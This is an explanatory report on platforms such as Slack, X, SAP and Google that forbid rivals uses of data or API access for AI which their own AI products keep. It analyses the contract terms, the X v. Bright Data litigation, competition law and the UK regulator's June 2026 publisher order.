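# Platforms that bar rivals from AI inputs they use for their own models

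## What it means for a rule-setter to exempt itself

In April 2026 SAP, whose software runs the accounts and supply chains of large businesses, changed the rules for its application programming interface (API), which other companies' software uses to connect to SAP's. Outside AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks by themselves, may now use the API only if they follow a design SAP endorses, according to PYMNTS's *ServiceNow, SAP and Workday Make AI Agents Pay to Play*. UC Today's *Enterprise Software Giants Are Changing the Rules on AI Agent Access* reports that SAP's own Joule Agents have approval, while the connectors that SAP's partners built for Microsoft's and Salesforce's AI do not.

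A company exempts itself from its own rule, in the sense that matters here, when three things are true:

1. The company controls an AI input, meaning anything a developer needs to build or improve an AI product: data, computing power, model outputs, or access to users.
2. It forbids others a particular use of that input, or charges them for it.
3. Its own AI business makes the same use.

An asymmetric term is a contract or policy rule that bans others from using an input in a way that the rule's author continues to use it. A company can hold itself to the same rule as others for one use of its data and exempt itself for another, so it makes little sense to label whole companies as asymmetric.

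The definition also does not depend on motive. SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, has told investors that the company does not intend to charge customers for access to their own data. There are also sensible reasons to be cautious about software that issues long chains of commands inside a payroll system. Whether or not those reasons justify the rule, it permits SAP's own agents.

### Why the exemption is usually a silence

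A company does not need to exempt itself from its own terms of service or developer agreements. These are licences, in which the owner of a service gives others permission to use it on certain conditions. The owner needs no permission, so the conditions do not apply to it.

Slack, the workplace messaging service that Salesforce bought in 2021, has API terms that limit how developers use data but place no such limits on Slack itself (Slack, 2025). Under these terms, which took effect on 10 October 2025, a company that offers its app to other organisations may not train large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) on what it gets through the API. It also may not export messages in bulk without a further agreement, or use one customer's data to benefit another.

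Slack's own use of the same messages rests on a separate contract with the customer. Under terms last updated on 27 February 2026 (Slack, 2026), the customer instructs Salesforce to process its data "to train models", among other purposes, for services the customer can use. Developers sign the API terms and customers sign the customer terms, so the asymmetry is visible only when the two are compared.

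The fact that a rule binds only outsiders proves very little about what the owner does with the input, because every licence does this, including those of companies with no AI ambitions. Evidence of the owner's own use has to come from elsewhere, usually privacy policies and product documentation. Data-protection law and promises to customers also constrain the owner. In its *Privacy Principles*, for instance, Slack promises not to train generative AI on customer data unless the customer opts in.

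### Changing the terms after others rely on them

Slack's API terms in force from September 2022 did not ban AI training or limit how long developers could keep data, but they already barred anyone from using the API to "replicate or compete with" Slack (Slack, 2022). Slack could also end the contract without cause or notice, and developers accepted any revision by continuing to use the API, so a careful lawyer would have seen the risk of relying on it.

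Many companies built on Slack's API, including Glean, which sells a tool that searches all of a company's applications. To do this well, Glean copied its customers' Slack messages into an index, a prepared store that software can search quickly and rank alongside emails and documents. On 29 May 2025, Slack's *API Terms of Service updates* (2025) announced tighter limits on storing and using data, effective immediately for new apps and on 30 June for existing ones. Cyprus Mail's *Salesforce blocks AI rivals from using Slack data according to reports* (2025) relayed reports that Glean and others could no longer index, copy or store Slack data for the long term. McLaughlin and Palazzolo's *Salesforce Blocks AI Rivals From Using Slack Data* reported that the block applied even when the customer had given permission. Glean told its customers that Slack was "hampering your ability to use your data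 with your chosen enterprise AI platform".

National Law Review's legal analysis *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025) describes the uses that Slack ended as common and warns that customers who had built internal models on Slack archives would have to redesign them. That warning now applies much less. Slack (2025) explained in an October 2025 notice that it had rearranged text to clarify that the section on its search APIs applies only to third parties. The training ban now applies to companies that supply apps to others, so the burden falls on the firms that compete with Salesforce for the customer's AI budget.

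Adding a restriction later is different from having it there at the start. A developer who reads a restrictive term before writing any code can easily go elsewhere. Two years later it has spent money on development, its customers expect the feature, and those customers' old messages are still in Slack. One month's notice does not undo any of that. The competition scholars Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, call this pattern a Venus Flytrap. A platform's owner attracts developers and users with generous, open terms, becomes dominant, then closes the platform and imposes worse terms on those inside. Their main example is Google's Android, which ran on about three quarters of the world's mobile devices by the time Google tightened its conditions.

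Slack fits the pattern only in part. It has a large rival in Microsoft Teams, and it soon restored narrower access. In October 2025 it began a limited release of a Real-time Search API that lets outside AI products query Slack messages without keeping them, and Slack (2026) announced the wider release on 17 February 2026. By then, by Slack's count, more than 50 partners were building on it, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In VentureBeat's *Slack is giving AI unprecedented access to your workplace conversations*, Slack's chief product officer, Rob Seaman, said the company took no share of their revenue at the outset. That may change, because Salesforce plans to make companies register outside AI agents, which The Information's *Salesforce Customers Brace For New Fees to Use Claude in Its Apps* describes as a step towards charging for them.

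### What data does at each stage

How much a ban hurts depends on what the rival wanted the data for. Developers use data at four points, and the requirements differ.

Pretraining comes first and produces the foundation model, a large general model that developers then adapt to many tasks. The developer trains the model on a huge amount of text, images or video, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the material well. The volume and variety of the data matter most, so a lab that cannot use one platform's posts can often use other sources instead. This is harder when a single owner holds most of the supply of some kind of material.

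Fine-tuning then adapts the model to particular jobs, generally with labelled examples of the task, as Vipra and Korinek (2023) explain in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*. These datasets are much smaller than those used in pre-training, and their relevance to the task matters more than their size. For example, a modest number of well-chosen customer-service exchanges can improve a customer-service bot more than a large amount of general chat.

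In live retrieval, software searches a store of documents when a user asks something, picks out relevant passages and passes them to the model with the question, leaving the model itself unchanged. Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API* gives the example of an employee who wants to know where yesterday's conversation with Jason about reporting left off. The software looks up the people called Jason, lets the employee choose one, searches for the messages, fetches the full thread and produces a summary. The model can do this without having seen any Slack messages in training, but it cannot answer without access to the conversation at that moment, and no other data can substitute for it.

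User feedback records how people used a product, including which results they clicked, which suggestions they accepted and what they corrected. Slack's search ranking learns from past searches and how people engaged with the results, and its autocomplete learns from the suggestions they accepted. A rival can't easily buy this data because it exists only once people use the product. Stucke and Ezrachi describe the resulting loop, in which more developers and users on a model send more data back to its owner, who improves the model, which attracts more developers.

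Data that helps at one stage may not help at another. A large archive of old public posts is useful for pretraining but not for answering a question about this morning. One firm's Slack history would barely improve the general ability of a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time), but an assistant that serves that firm needs it. A ban on training that still allows retrieval is therefore mild for a company that sells assistants but severe for one that trains models.

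### What the practice is not

A rule-setter that exempts itself closely resembles an ordinary owner. A retailer that trains a model on its own sales records, which no outsider has ever seen, is using its property. An asymmetric term typically appears where the owner lets others use an input for some purposes but not for AI. *X ban using its content or API to fine-tune or train large* (Vidonne, 2025) records that X, the social network now in the same group as the AI developer xAI, lets developers build on its posts but has barred them since June 2025 from training foundation or frontier models on them. The distinction is less clear for inputs that were never open to anyone, such as a search engine's logs of what people typed and clicked.

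An exclusive licence favours a customer, because the owner sells permission to one outside company and refuses the others. Under British copyright law, such a licence excludes even the owner, which is the opposite of self-exemption.

Self-preferencing means that a platform treats its own products better than rivals' products on the platform. Google, for example, put its own shopping service at the top of its search results, and in 2024 the EU's highest court upheld a fine against it for doing so. A platform can do this without any written rule. An asymmetric term can hurt even companies that sell nothing on the platform, such as a lab that wants posts for training.

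Refusal to supply, which US lawyers call refusal to deal, is the legal category for a dominant firm's decision not to deal with a rival. An asymmetric term may amount to a partial refusal, since the owner still supplies the input for other purposes. But the category does not cover asymmetric terms written by companies with a tiny share of their market.

### Two hard cases: Reddit and Slack

Reddit controls a valuable input and charges for it. Its 2023 API terms were the first to bar AI training without permission from those who hold rights in the posts, The Decoder reported, and a year later its chief executive told reporters that anyone who wants to crawl the site needs "some sort of agreement", according to Axios' *Reddit CEO* (2024). Reddit has no frontier lab, so for pretraining it is a seller of data, and its rules look like terms of sale. *Your personal data is used for automated decision-making,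 profiling or AI training* (Dr_Jeff, 2026), an entry on a site where volunteers annotate user terms, quotes Reddit's terms as including the right to train AI models on posts, but that right does not meet the definition of self-exemption while it is unused. Retrieval is less clear, because Reddit's AI search feature, Reddit Answers, draws on the same posts that Reddit charges others to reach.

Slack is a harder case, and the answer differs by use. For training, Slack's generative features run on language models from outside suppliers, which Slack hosts itself. According to a Slack help page, which repeats the point for many features, the generative model never trains on customer data. On that evidence, Slack does not itself do what its ban on training language models forbids others to do, even if its customer contract reserves a wider right. The evidence is less clear for its smaller predictive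 models, which rank search results or suggest channels. According to the *Privacy Principles*, Slack's systems analyse messages to develop such models, but according to the help page, the ones shared across customers do not learn from customer data.

Slack keeps its customers' messages, searches all of them, and extends its AI search to files in Google Drive, SharePoint and Box, which is very close to what Glean sells. A rival has to send one query at a time and may not keep the results beyond the immediate need. Rivals can search by meaning only for customers whose plan includes Slack's own AI search. For everyone else the API matches keywords, so a query for "revenue" will miss a message about "profit", and a rival's answers are worse for customers who have not bought Slack's competing product.

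Slack justifies the restriction on security grounds, and the concern has substance. Seaman argues that live search keeps the data in Slack, under its existing permissions, and avoids duplicates in other systems. A copy held elsewhere needs its own access controls, which can lag when a channel turns private or an employee leaves, and a break-in at the vendor would expose years of conversation. The justification is weakest on consent, because Slack says customers own their data but doesn't let a company that has weighed these risks have Glean hold a copy. Security standards for vendors would have been a narrower remedy.

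Salesforce has not shut rivals out either. In *Salesforce employees are confused about why the company is promoting a competitor*, Constantin (2026) reported that Anthropic launched an assistant inside Slack in June 2026 and that some Salesforce employees saw it as a direct competitor to their own products. Slack meets the definition for lasting storage and search but, on present evidence, not for training language models. It remains fairly open to rivals who accept live search on its terms.

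### The competition law a newcomer needs

Competition law does not forbid asymmetric terms as such. In both the EU and the United States, a case against a single firm's conduct starts with market power, which is the ability to keep prices high or terms poor for a sustained period without losing so many customers that this becomes unprofitable. To test for it, lawyers define a market as the set of products that customers treat as substitutes, then look at the firm's share of it and how easily newcomers could enter.

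Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits firms from abusing a dominant position, though holding one is legal. A dominant firm has enough market power to act largely without regard to competitors and customers. Abuse includes imposing unfair trading conditions and limiting technical development in ways that harm consumers. A firm can defend a restriction by showing that it has an objective justification, such as security, and goes no further than necessary.

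Section 2 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 makes it unlawful to monopolize a market. Courts look for monopoly power that a company gained or kept by means other than a better product, business skill or luck. They leave even monopolists wide freedom to choose their trading partners. Ending a profitable arrangement that it entered voluntarily is one of the few things that can count against a monopolist, so a change of terms can matter more in an American court than a restriction that was there from the start.

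The harm at issue is foreclosure, or shutting rivals out of an input or a route to customers, either completely or by making it worse or more expensive. Vertical integration, where one company owns successive stages of production, gives that company a motive to do this. A company that sells only data gains from every buyer, but one that also sells the AI product may gain more by turning some buyers away.

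The outcome for Slack would depend almost entirely on how a court defined the market. Slack is hard to call dominant in workplace messaging. In 2020 Slack itself complained to the European Commission that Microsoft was using its Office software to push Teams onto customers. A company in Glean's position would argue for a much narrower market, access to the messages a business has already written in Slack, where Slack is the only supplier. American courts are wary of markets that consist of a single company's product, though they have sometimes accepted them where customers were locked in before the terms changed.

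## X and xAI: a ban on training with posts

X, the social network formerly called Twitter, has put its own exemption in writing, which most companies never do. In *Restricted Use Cases*, a page of guidance for outside developers, X forbids anyone to train or fine-tune foundation and frontier models on its content, "with the exception of Grok". Grok is the chatbot of xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 to build frontier models. It is unclear how much the rule achieves, because X does not own the posts it restricts, and a federal judge has counted this against the company.

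### From open crawling to a ban

Twitter's terms once let anyone crawl the site (copy its pages automatically) as long as the crawler obeyed robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists what automated visitors may fetch. TechRadar's *Twitter's Terms of Service now bans AI data scraping* (2023) reported that X ended this on 29 September 2023, prohibiting "crawling or scraping the Services in any form" without its written consent. Fortune (2023) noted that in a new privacy policy, effective the same day, X reserved the right to train AI models on the information it collects and on publicly available information. X was therefore restricting others' access to data it could use for its own AI some twenty months before the better-known training ban. In 2023, X and xAI were still separate companies, though Musk controlled both.

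X announced its next change on 16 October 2024, to take effect on 15 November. X's summary for users, *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2024), presented the AI part as a clarification of how X itself might use people's information. But a passage of the policy quoted by Fortune (2024) also allowed outside "collaborators" to use a person's data for "their own independent purposes", including training their own AI models, unless that person opted out. X did not make clear how to opt out.

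The terms that took effect on the same day charge $15,000 to anyone who breaks them and views or requests more than a million posts in 24 hours. The Knight Institute (2024), a free-speech centre at Columbia University, linked this to a case X had recently lost against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research group that had scraped its posts. The court dismissed the suit because the only losses X could point to came from what the group published. The new terms fix the sum in advance, as liquidated damages, so X no longer has to prove a loss. At 1.5 cents a post, a lab that copied one day's posts would owe $7.5 million, going by X's own figure of 500 million posts a day.

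xAI bought X in an exchange of shares in March 2025. On 4 June X added a line to its developer agreement that bars developers from using its API or content "to fine-tune or train a foundation or frontier model". Mehta (2025), in *X changes its terms to bar training of AI models*, pointed out that the line followed the purchase. Vidonne thought X was probably keeping the posts for its own models, and also saw room for exclusive deals with chosen partners. The ten weeks between purchase and ban suit the first explanation. The second also has something going for it, since X had opened its privacy policy to partners half a year earlier.

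SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI, including X, in February 2026. The rules on data hardly changed, and X's *Developer Guidelines*, as they stood in late November 2026, still list AI training as "Prohibited (except for Grok)". X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026) announced terms, in force since 9 October, that extend the company's rules on lawsuits to its corporate affiliates. ConductAtlas' *X Terms of Service*, a machine-written summary from a service that archives companies' terms, lists SpaceX, SpaceXAI and Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX bought, among those affiliates. Users had already given up class actions against X. Where the law permits, they now also give up class actions and jury trials against the companies that train the models. The loss of class actions matters because few people will go to court alone over the training value of their own posts.

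### Who may do what with a post

X has the widest rights. Users grant it a worldwide, royalty-free licence that it can pass on to others, and the licence explicitly covers training generative AI. Users receive no money. Under the terms quoted in CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*, access to the service is "sufficient compensation". Such licences are common. ConductAtlas' *License Includes AI and Machine Learning Training* (2026) lists a similar clause at 211 of the 343 platforms its software follows, but the software matches loosely and counted a Credit Karma warning that chatbots make mistakes.

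The clause on collaborators is rarer, and no other platform that ConductAtlas follows has an equivalent, according to its *Third-Party AI Training Data Sharing (Opt-Out)*. The clause remains in the privacy policy dated 15 January 2026 and applies to users unless they opt out. Separately, a passage of the terms of service that ConductAtlas reproduces lets X make posts available to other companies. X can therefore sell an outside lab the same permission that it withholds from developers. These clauses give X the right to make such a sale, but they are not evidence that it has made one.

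Developers who use the API get much less. In the current developer agreement, X (2025) bans them from training on copies of posts or works derived from them, and from letting anyone else do so. X repeats the ban word for word in the contract for customers who pay per call. The ban's scope is uncertain because the agreement covers "foundation or frontier" models without defining either term, while the guidelines forbid developers to train any AI or machine-learning model on X data. A company that trained a small program to sort posts into complaints and praise would probably comply with the agreement but breach the guidelines.

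A developer who embeds X posts in a web page gives X a licence to access, index and store that page "by any means, including web spiders and/or crawlers". The licence doesn't mention training, but it covers the kind of automated copying that X prohibits on its own pages.

### What Grok gets from X

There is good evidence that X has used posts to train Grok. The 2024 notice directed users to a setting that controls "whether your data is used for Grok training", which was on by default. In August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which oversees X's handling of personal data in the EU, went to court over the training of Grok on Europeans' public posts. X agreed to stop using the posts it had collected for that purpose between May and August. Outsiders don't know how many posts went into each version of Grok, what share of the training text they made up, or how X filtered them. The later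 discussion of what exempting firms gain covers how far the posts have improved Grok.

Live access to X posts may be worth more than training on them, because posts written within minutes of an event such as an earthquake have few substitutes. When xAI launched Grok in November 2023, it advertised real-time knowledge from X as the chatbot's distinguishing feature. It has since sold developers a tool that lets its models search posts.

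The training ban does not cover retrieval. A rival assistant could in principle fetch posts through the API and show them to its users, if X approved the use and the rival stayed within the volume limits. However, X also forbids developers from building anything "substitute or similar" to its own applications. Grok is part of the X app, so X could argue that any general assistant drawing on its posts breaks this rule. X could therefore use the rule to restrict retrieval by assistants that compete with its own.

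The third benefit is feedback. Since January 2026 X's terms have counted users' prompts and the chatbot's outputs as content, CryptoSlate reports, which brings conversations with Grok under the training licence. People can also tag Grok beneath a post and get a public reply. Under X's guidelines, the developer of any other bot that writes replies with AI needs X's approval first, and the bot may reply only to people who have engaged with it, once per interaction. Those limits are reasonable because automated replies are a major source of spam, but they also give Grok a supply of users, and of reactions to its answers, that no outside chatbot can get on X without X's consent. xAI presumably learns from those reactions, though the terms show only that it is allowed to.

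### Binding people who never signed

X's developer agreement binds only developers, and most companies that want posts for training can instead copy them from the website or buy them from someone who has. X tried to stop this in 2023 by suing Bright Data, an Israeli company that collects and sells data from public web pages and sells tools for collecting it. X claimed that Bright Data had accessed its systems improperly and had copied and sold posts.

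On 9 May 2024 William Alsup, a federal judge in San Francisco, dismissed both of X's claims against Bright Data. The claim about access failed for lack of detail. X had alleged only that Bright Data visited public pages, which requires no false account, and had not explained how the visits harmed its servers.

The complaint about copying failed on a point of law that bears directly on any training ban. X used state law, mainly contract, to stop the copying, and under a doctrine called preemption federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that upset its balance. The users own the copyright in their posts, and X holds only a non-exclusive licence, yet it wanted to keep others from copying as if it were the owner. In a later order that restates the ruling, Alsup (2024), in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*, explained that X would then enjoy the benefits of owning the posts and escape the burdens,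 because US law shields platforms from much of the liability for content that belongs to others. He found three conflicts with copyright law:

1. Authors have the right to let others copy their posts, and X's terms would take that choice away from them.
2. Copyright law allows some copying without permission, known as fair use, and X's terms had no such exception.
3. Nobody can own plain facts, such as who follows whom, and X's terms would have locked those up too.

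This ruling went further than Bright Data needed. According to Courthouse News, the company had also argued that X could not create a contract by putting a link to its terms at the bottom of a page. If Bright Data had won on that ground, X could have responded by making every visitor click "I agree", but preemption defeats the contract claim even where there is a contract.

X filed a more detailed complaint, and in November 2024 Alsup revived the part of the case about access. X alleged that a single scraper burdens its servers at least a million times as much as an ordinary user. It said scrapers made up only three to five per cent of its traffic overall, but 10 to 20 per cent at some moments and 99 per cent of requests in some parts of the site. X said it was buying 10 to 20 per cent more server capacity than it would otherwise need, for over $100 million a year. It also alleged that most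 of its content had been behind a login since July 2023, so scraping on Bright Data's scale required many fake accounts. A judge takes such allegations as true at that stage, and nobody had yet tested them.

X's claims about copying remained dismissed. X had conceded that its users may sell or license their posts to others, including Bright Data. A rival lab could therefore, in principle, train on X posts with the users' permission and without X's, but no lab can practically negotiate with the users who write 500 million posts a day.

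Under this reasoning, X's power over outsiders comes from controlling access to its site. X can require a login, limit how many pages each visitor sees, and sue those who get in by deception or overload its servers. If a lab obtains the posts without deceiving X or overloading its servers, X has very little to sue over. The reasoning might even help a developer who agreed to the training ban. X can cut off the developer's API access for breaking the ban, but a claim for damages over training on other people's posts would look much like the claim that Alsup dismissed. His ruling did not concern the API, so this is an inference.

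Other courts do not have to follow him, and the law on scraping is unsettled. In July 2026 a Manhattan judge let most of Reddit's case against the scraping company SerpApi proceed, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now* reported that a California judge dismissed Google's claims against SerpApi for now in the same month, because Google had not plausibly alleged that its anti-scraping system operated with the copyright owners' authority. X's prospects on appeal look poor. In September 2026 it asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, to revive its claims over the scraping of posts for research on hate speech. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* described the judges as sceptical, and one questioned the claim for contract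 damages.

### X's reasons

X's best argument is that scraping is expensive. If its figures are right, scrapers impose large costs on X and give it nothing in return, and a platform that could not stop them would have less reason to keep any page public. But this argument supports a ban on scraping much better than a ban on training. X meters and charges for API use, and once it has delivered a post and been paid, its server costs are the same whether the developer puts the post on a dashboard or trains a model on it.

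The property argument is weaker. X told the court that it had an interest in the organisation and aggregation of its data, which it assembles at great expense. Alsup compared X to a historian who compiles quotations and facts into a manuscript, from which a second historian extracts only those quotations and facts. The first may feel cheated, but American copyright law does not reward the labour of collecting things that belong to others or to nobody.

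Income is also a coherent reason for the ban. Advertising revenue fell after Musk bought the company, and licensing posts for training, as Reddit does, could make up some of the loss. An owner that plans to sell training rights at a high price cannot include them in a standard developer contract. Income would be more convincing as a full explanation if X offered those rights to anyone at a stated price. Under the present terms, a lab that wants them must seek a deal with a direct competitor.

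X's lawyers also raised privacy, arguing that X cannot ensure a scraper deletes a post when its author does. The concern is fair, but it is hard to reconcile with X's policy of giving users' data to outside collaborators for training unless the users object. Deleting a post does not remove what a model, including Grok, has already learned from it. Alsup observed that X had not sued to protect any of these interests and was happy to allow copying "so long as it gets paid".

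### The competition objection

In December 2024, Bright Data filed counterclaims against X under the Sherman Act (Eric Goldman's blog, *Catching Up on the Heavyweight Scraping Battle Between X and Bright Data*, 2025). It accused X of monopolising a market in "public-square data" (Varona, *X Loses Bid To Toss Data Scraper's Antitrust Counterclaims*, 2025) to boost xAI and Grok (Bloomberg Law, *X Must Face AI Antitrust Lawsuit From Israeli Data Scraper*, 2025). X answered that antitrust law does not compel an online service to open its systems to rivals (Bloomberg Law, *X Looks to Beat AI Antitrust Claims From Israeli Data Company*, 2025).

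X's answer is strong as a general statement of American law, but on 18 April 2025 Alsup let most of the counterclaims proceed. According to MLex's *X Corp. must face US antitrust claims in data-scraping case, judge rules* (2025), X's agreement barred its data customers, and any X user, from ever buying from a business that scrapes X's public pages, and backed the ban with liquidated damages. The judge found it plausible that nobody bound by such terms would buy from any scraper. The terms went beyond X's freedom to refuse to supply a rival, because they tried to control what its customers bought from others.

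The ruling therefore helps a challenger to the training ban only a little. X added the ban seven weeks later, so the judge did not consider it, and the ban is closer to an ordinary refusal to supply. A challenger would also have to show that public-square data is a real market and that X dominates it. That is hard for training text, since Reddit, news sites and other social networks all hold large amounts of public conversation. It would be easier for live posts about breaking news, where X has fewer close competitors, but the written ban does not apply there.

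No court considered the evidence. In June 2025 the two sides reported a settlement in principle and the judge stayed the case, according to Law360's *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*. The Ninth Circuit had raised the concern behind the counterclaims in an earlier dispute over the scraping of LinkedIn. In a decision that Alsup quoted against X, it warned that platforms with free rein over data they do not own might create "information monopolies".

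X and xAI made a similar argument about their own exclusion in August 2025, when they sued Apple and OpenAI in a federal court in Texas. They alleged that Apple, by building ChatGPT and no other chatbot into the iPhone's software, had shut Grok out of a vast number of users and given OpenAI the stream of prompts that a chatbot needs to improve. They also accused Apple of holding Grok down in its App Store rankings. The judge declined to dismiss the suit that autumn, allowing both sides to start gathering evidence.

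The two positions do not strictly contradict each other. Apple chose one outside partner, which is closer to an exclusive licence than to self-exemption, and a lawyer for X could argue that a company keeping its data to itself differs from two companies agreeing to exclude a third. But the complaint against Apple depends on the idea that whoever controls access to users and their prompts can hold back a rival's AI. X has that control over its own site, where Grok may answer freely and other chatbots need permission.

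## Google: YouTube videos and publishers' pages

Google trains Gemini, one of the most capable families of AI models, and owns both YouTube and the search engine most people use to find web pages. YouTube resembles X in that creators upload videos under terms Google writes. Publishers, meaning anyone who puts pages on the web, keep their pages on their own servers, where Google doesn't set the rules. But most of them need Google Search to send them readers, so they have found it very hard to refuse Google anything.

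### What creators grant and what outsiders may take

*European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes*, published by SCL, a British association of technology lawyers, summarizes the Commission's account of YouTube's terms. Creators can't upload videos without letting Google use their data for several purposes, including training generative AI models, and Google doesn't pay them for the content. Rival developers may not train their models on YouTube content. YouTube does share advertising revenue with many creators, so the complaint about payment concerns AI training rather than hosting.

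YouTube's help page *Your content & third-party training* describes the one approved way around the ban. Creators can turn on a setting, off by default, that lets outside companies train on their videos.

| | Google | Outside developers |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to train | Comes with every upload | None unless the creator turns on the setting |
| The creator's choice | No refusal, short of not uploading | Some companies, all or none, and the creator can change it at any time |
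| Getting the videos | Google already has them | YouTube may share them, but its terms prohibit scraping |
| Payment for training | None, according to the Commission | YouTube arranges none |

YouTube shares videos with outside companies only if the creator opts in, whereas X shares posts with outside collaborators unless the user objects, so YouTube better protects creators who dislike AI training from outside companies. YouTube's ban is also less strict than X's, because a rival lab can apply to join the list of companies that creators can choose from. A lab on the list can then use software to check whether each video's creator has given permission.

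The setting probably gives rivals little access. Everyone with rights in a video must agree, so a travel film with a pop song may need the record label's consent as well as the traveller's. Even then, YouTube promises only that it "may" share the video. Creators earn nothing through YouTube for agreeing, and YouTube warns them that it can't control what an outside company does. The default keeps rivals out, and people rarely change a default when they gain nothing by it.

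### Whether creators can refuse Google

Google confirmed to CNBC in June 2025 that it trains Gemini and its video generator, Veo 3, on YouTube videos. It said it used only part of YouTube's library of about 20 billion videos, but did not say how much. Even one per cent would be 200 million videos. TheWrap's *YouTube Videos Are Being Used to Train Google's AI 'Responsibly'* reported that YouTube had described the practice in a blog post the previous September, but that few people had noticed.

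Creators had no way to opt out at the time. OECD's *Google Uses YouTube Videos to Train AI Without Creators' Consent* (2025), an AI-written entry in a public log of AI incidents, adds that most creators had never explicitly consented. Part of the dispute is whether a clause in the terms of service counts as consent, and Google would say it does.

The position seems not to have changed since. In July 2026 the help page still offered a choice only about outside companies, not about Google's own models. This is good evidence but not proof, because YouTube might announce an option for Google's models elsewhere.

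Google can reasonably argue that creators get a great deal in return. It stores and streams their videos for free, finds them an audience, and has long used uploads to improve the service, for example by generating captions. This argument is persuasive for captions, which help the people whose videos were used, but much less so for Veo, which generates video that could compete with the creators' own. A creator might well allow their videos to be used for captions but not for Veo, and the licence doesn't offer that choice.

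### How a website controls what Google does with its pages

Google collects web pages with a crawler called Googlebot. *Publisher Conduct Requirement*, a consultation paper published by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority in January 2026, explains that one Googlebot visit supplies many products. Google uses the copied page for ordinary search results, AI answers inside Search, AI products outside Search such as the Gemini assistant, and developing the models behind them all. A site that wants to allow only some of these uses therefore has to let Googlebot in and then restrict what Google does with the copy.

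A site has had four ways to hold its pages back, from the bluntest to the narrowest:

1. It can block Googlebot in its robots.txt file. Google then can't read the pages for any purpose, including search.
2. It can mark a page "noindex". Googlebot still reads the page, but Google leaves it out of the index, so it appears neither in the ordinary results nor in the AI answers.
3. It can mark a page "nosnippet". The link stays in the ordinary results, but Google shows no text from the page beneath it and doesn't use the page as a direct input to AI answers in Search.
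4. It can refuse "Google-Extended" in robots.txt. Despite the name, this is not a separate crawler. It is a label that limits the use of pages that Googlebot has fetched anyway.

Google-Extended keeps a site's pages out of the training of future Gemini models for the Gemini apps and for Vertex AI, Google's service for selling its models to developers. It also keeps them out of grounding, the industry's word for live retrieval, in products such as the Gemini assistant.

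Google-Extended doesn't cover grounding inside Search. Refusing it has no effect on AI Overviews, the summaries that Google puts above the links, or AI Mode, its conversational version of search, because both count as Search features. A newspaper that refused it could still see Google summarise its reporting at the top of the results page, and Google could still use the same pages to fine-tune the models that write those summaries. The CMA also found it unclear how far Google-Extended applied to Google's other AI products outside search.

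### Why refusing AI Overviews put search traffic at risk

Google says it doesn't use Google-Extended to rank pages, so a site can block it without losing readers, but blocking it doesn't keep the site's pages out of AI Overviews. Of the controls that did, nosnippet was the least restrictive, but it also removed the text beneath a page's link in search results. People decide whether to click partly by reading that text, so fewer of them click on a bare headline.

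The best estimate of that loss comes from Google. In February 2019, while campaigning against a European copyright directive, it published research in which showing less detail from publishers' pages cut their traffic by 45 per cent. The figure may be high, because Google had an interest in showing that sites gain a lot from snippets. The experiment also predates AI summaries, so the loss may differ on today's results page. But Google would find the figure awkward to dispute, and a news site could hardly accept a loss close to it. In data that the CMA collected from a group of news publishers, Google sent them 37 per cent of their online referrals, more than all other outside sources combined.

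Google told the regulator that Search is an integrated product, not a set of separable features. This is partly fair, as Google has long shown extracts from other people's pages, despite publishers' complaints. But a snippet mostly encourages people to visit the page, while a good summary can make the visit unnecessary.

None of this meets the definition of an asymmetric term, because Google doesn't control publishers' pages or forbid anyone else to use them. But Google has a right of access that its rivals lack. A publisher can block another AI company's crawler without losing any readers from Google, and can ask that company for money before letting it in, but it could not do the same to Google. The CMA concluded that Google could obtain content for AI answers in a way its competitors cannot match. The effect on rivals resembles that of a self-exempting rule, although Google did not need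 to impose one.

### The UK order of June 2026

In October 2025 the CMA designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search, which lets the regulator impose rules of conduct on the company under a 2024 Act. It did so for publishers on 3 June 2026. Its final decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), gives publishers control that nosnippet never did. Google must let them withhold pages from its AI, for both training and grounding, inside and outside Search. Google may not lower a site's ranking in ordinary results because its publisher opts out, and the order also guards against retaliation in other countries.

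Google must tell publishers how often its AI features show their content and how often people click through. It must also label visits that come from those features, so that publishers can check whether the visitors stay, subscribe or leave at once. Finally, Google must take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately, and give users a clear way to reach them.

The decision records much argument over how burdensome the controls would be, and Google often softened its objections when questioned. The first proposal did not cover fine-tuning of the models inside Search. Publishers warned that if they refused retrieval, Google could fine-tune on the same pages instead. Google answered that a control on fine-tuning might damage its ability to rank pages and to innovate, but later told the CMA that it did not expect to have to build an extra control to comply. Google also objected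 that controls for individual pages would require constant re-crawling. The CMA saw no evidence of this, and Google accepted that it could build those controls in nine months.

Google's complaint about free-riding has more merit. If publishers could allow grounding but refuse training, they would keep the visits that AI answers send them without contributing to the models that produce those answers. The regulator did not require separate controls for grounding and training, mainly because it saw no evidence that publishers needed them and feared extra complexity. It also did not require separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode, which some publishers had requested because they felt unable to leave AI Overviews, the more prominent of the two.

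Many publishers wanted a stronger remedy, which the decision calls crawler separation. Google would have to use one crawler for search and another for AI, and a site could block the second. Publishers could then see the block working and would rely less on Google's promise to honour a label. A trade association noted that Microsoft and OpenAI already run separate crawlers. Google called the idea an extreme structural remedy, and Microsoft, its main rival in search, agreed that it would be disproportionate. The CMA judged that separation would work about as well as better controls but cost considerably more, partly because Googlebot does about half of all the crawling on the web. It also thought Google would still need monitoring, because it could move pages from one internal system to another.

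The order does not require Google to remove what its models learned from a page before the publisher withdrew it. Google may not pay somebody else to crawl a site that has opted out, but it may use open-source datasets that contain the same pages, on the ground that anyone can use them. The duties apply only to what Google shows to users in the UK. *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google announced an opt-out for Search on the day of the order and said it would extend it worldwide. Google is not legally obliged to offer it outside the UK.

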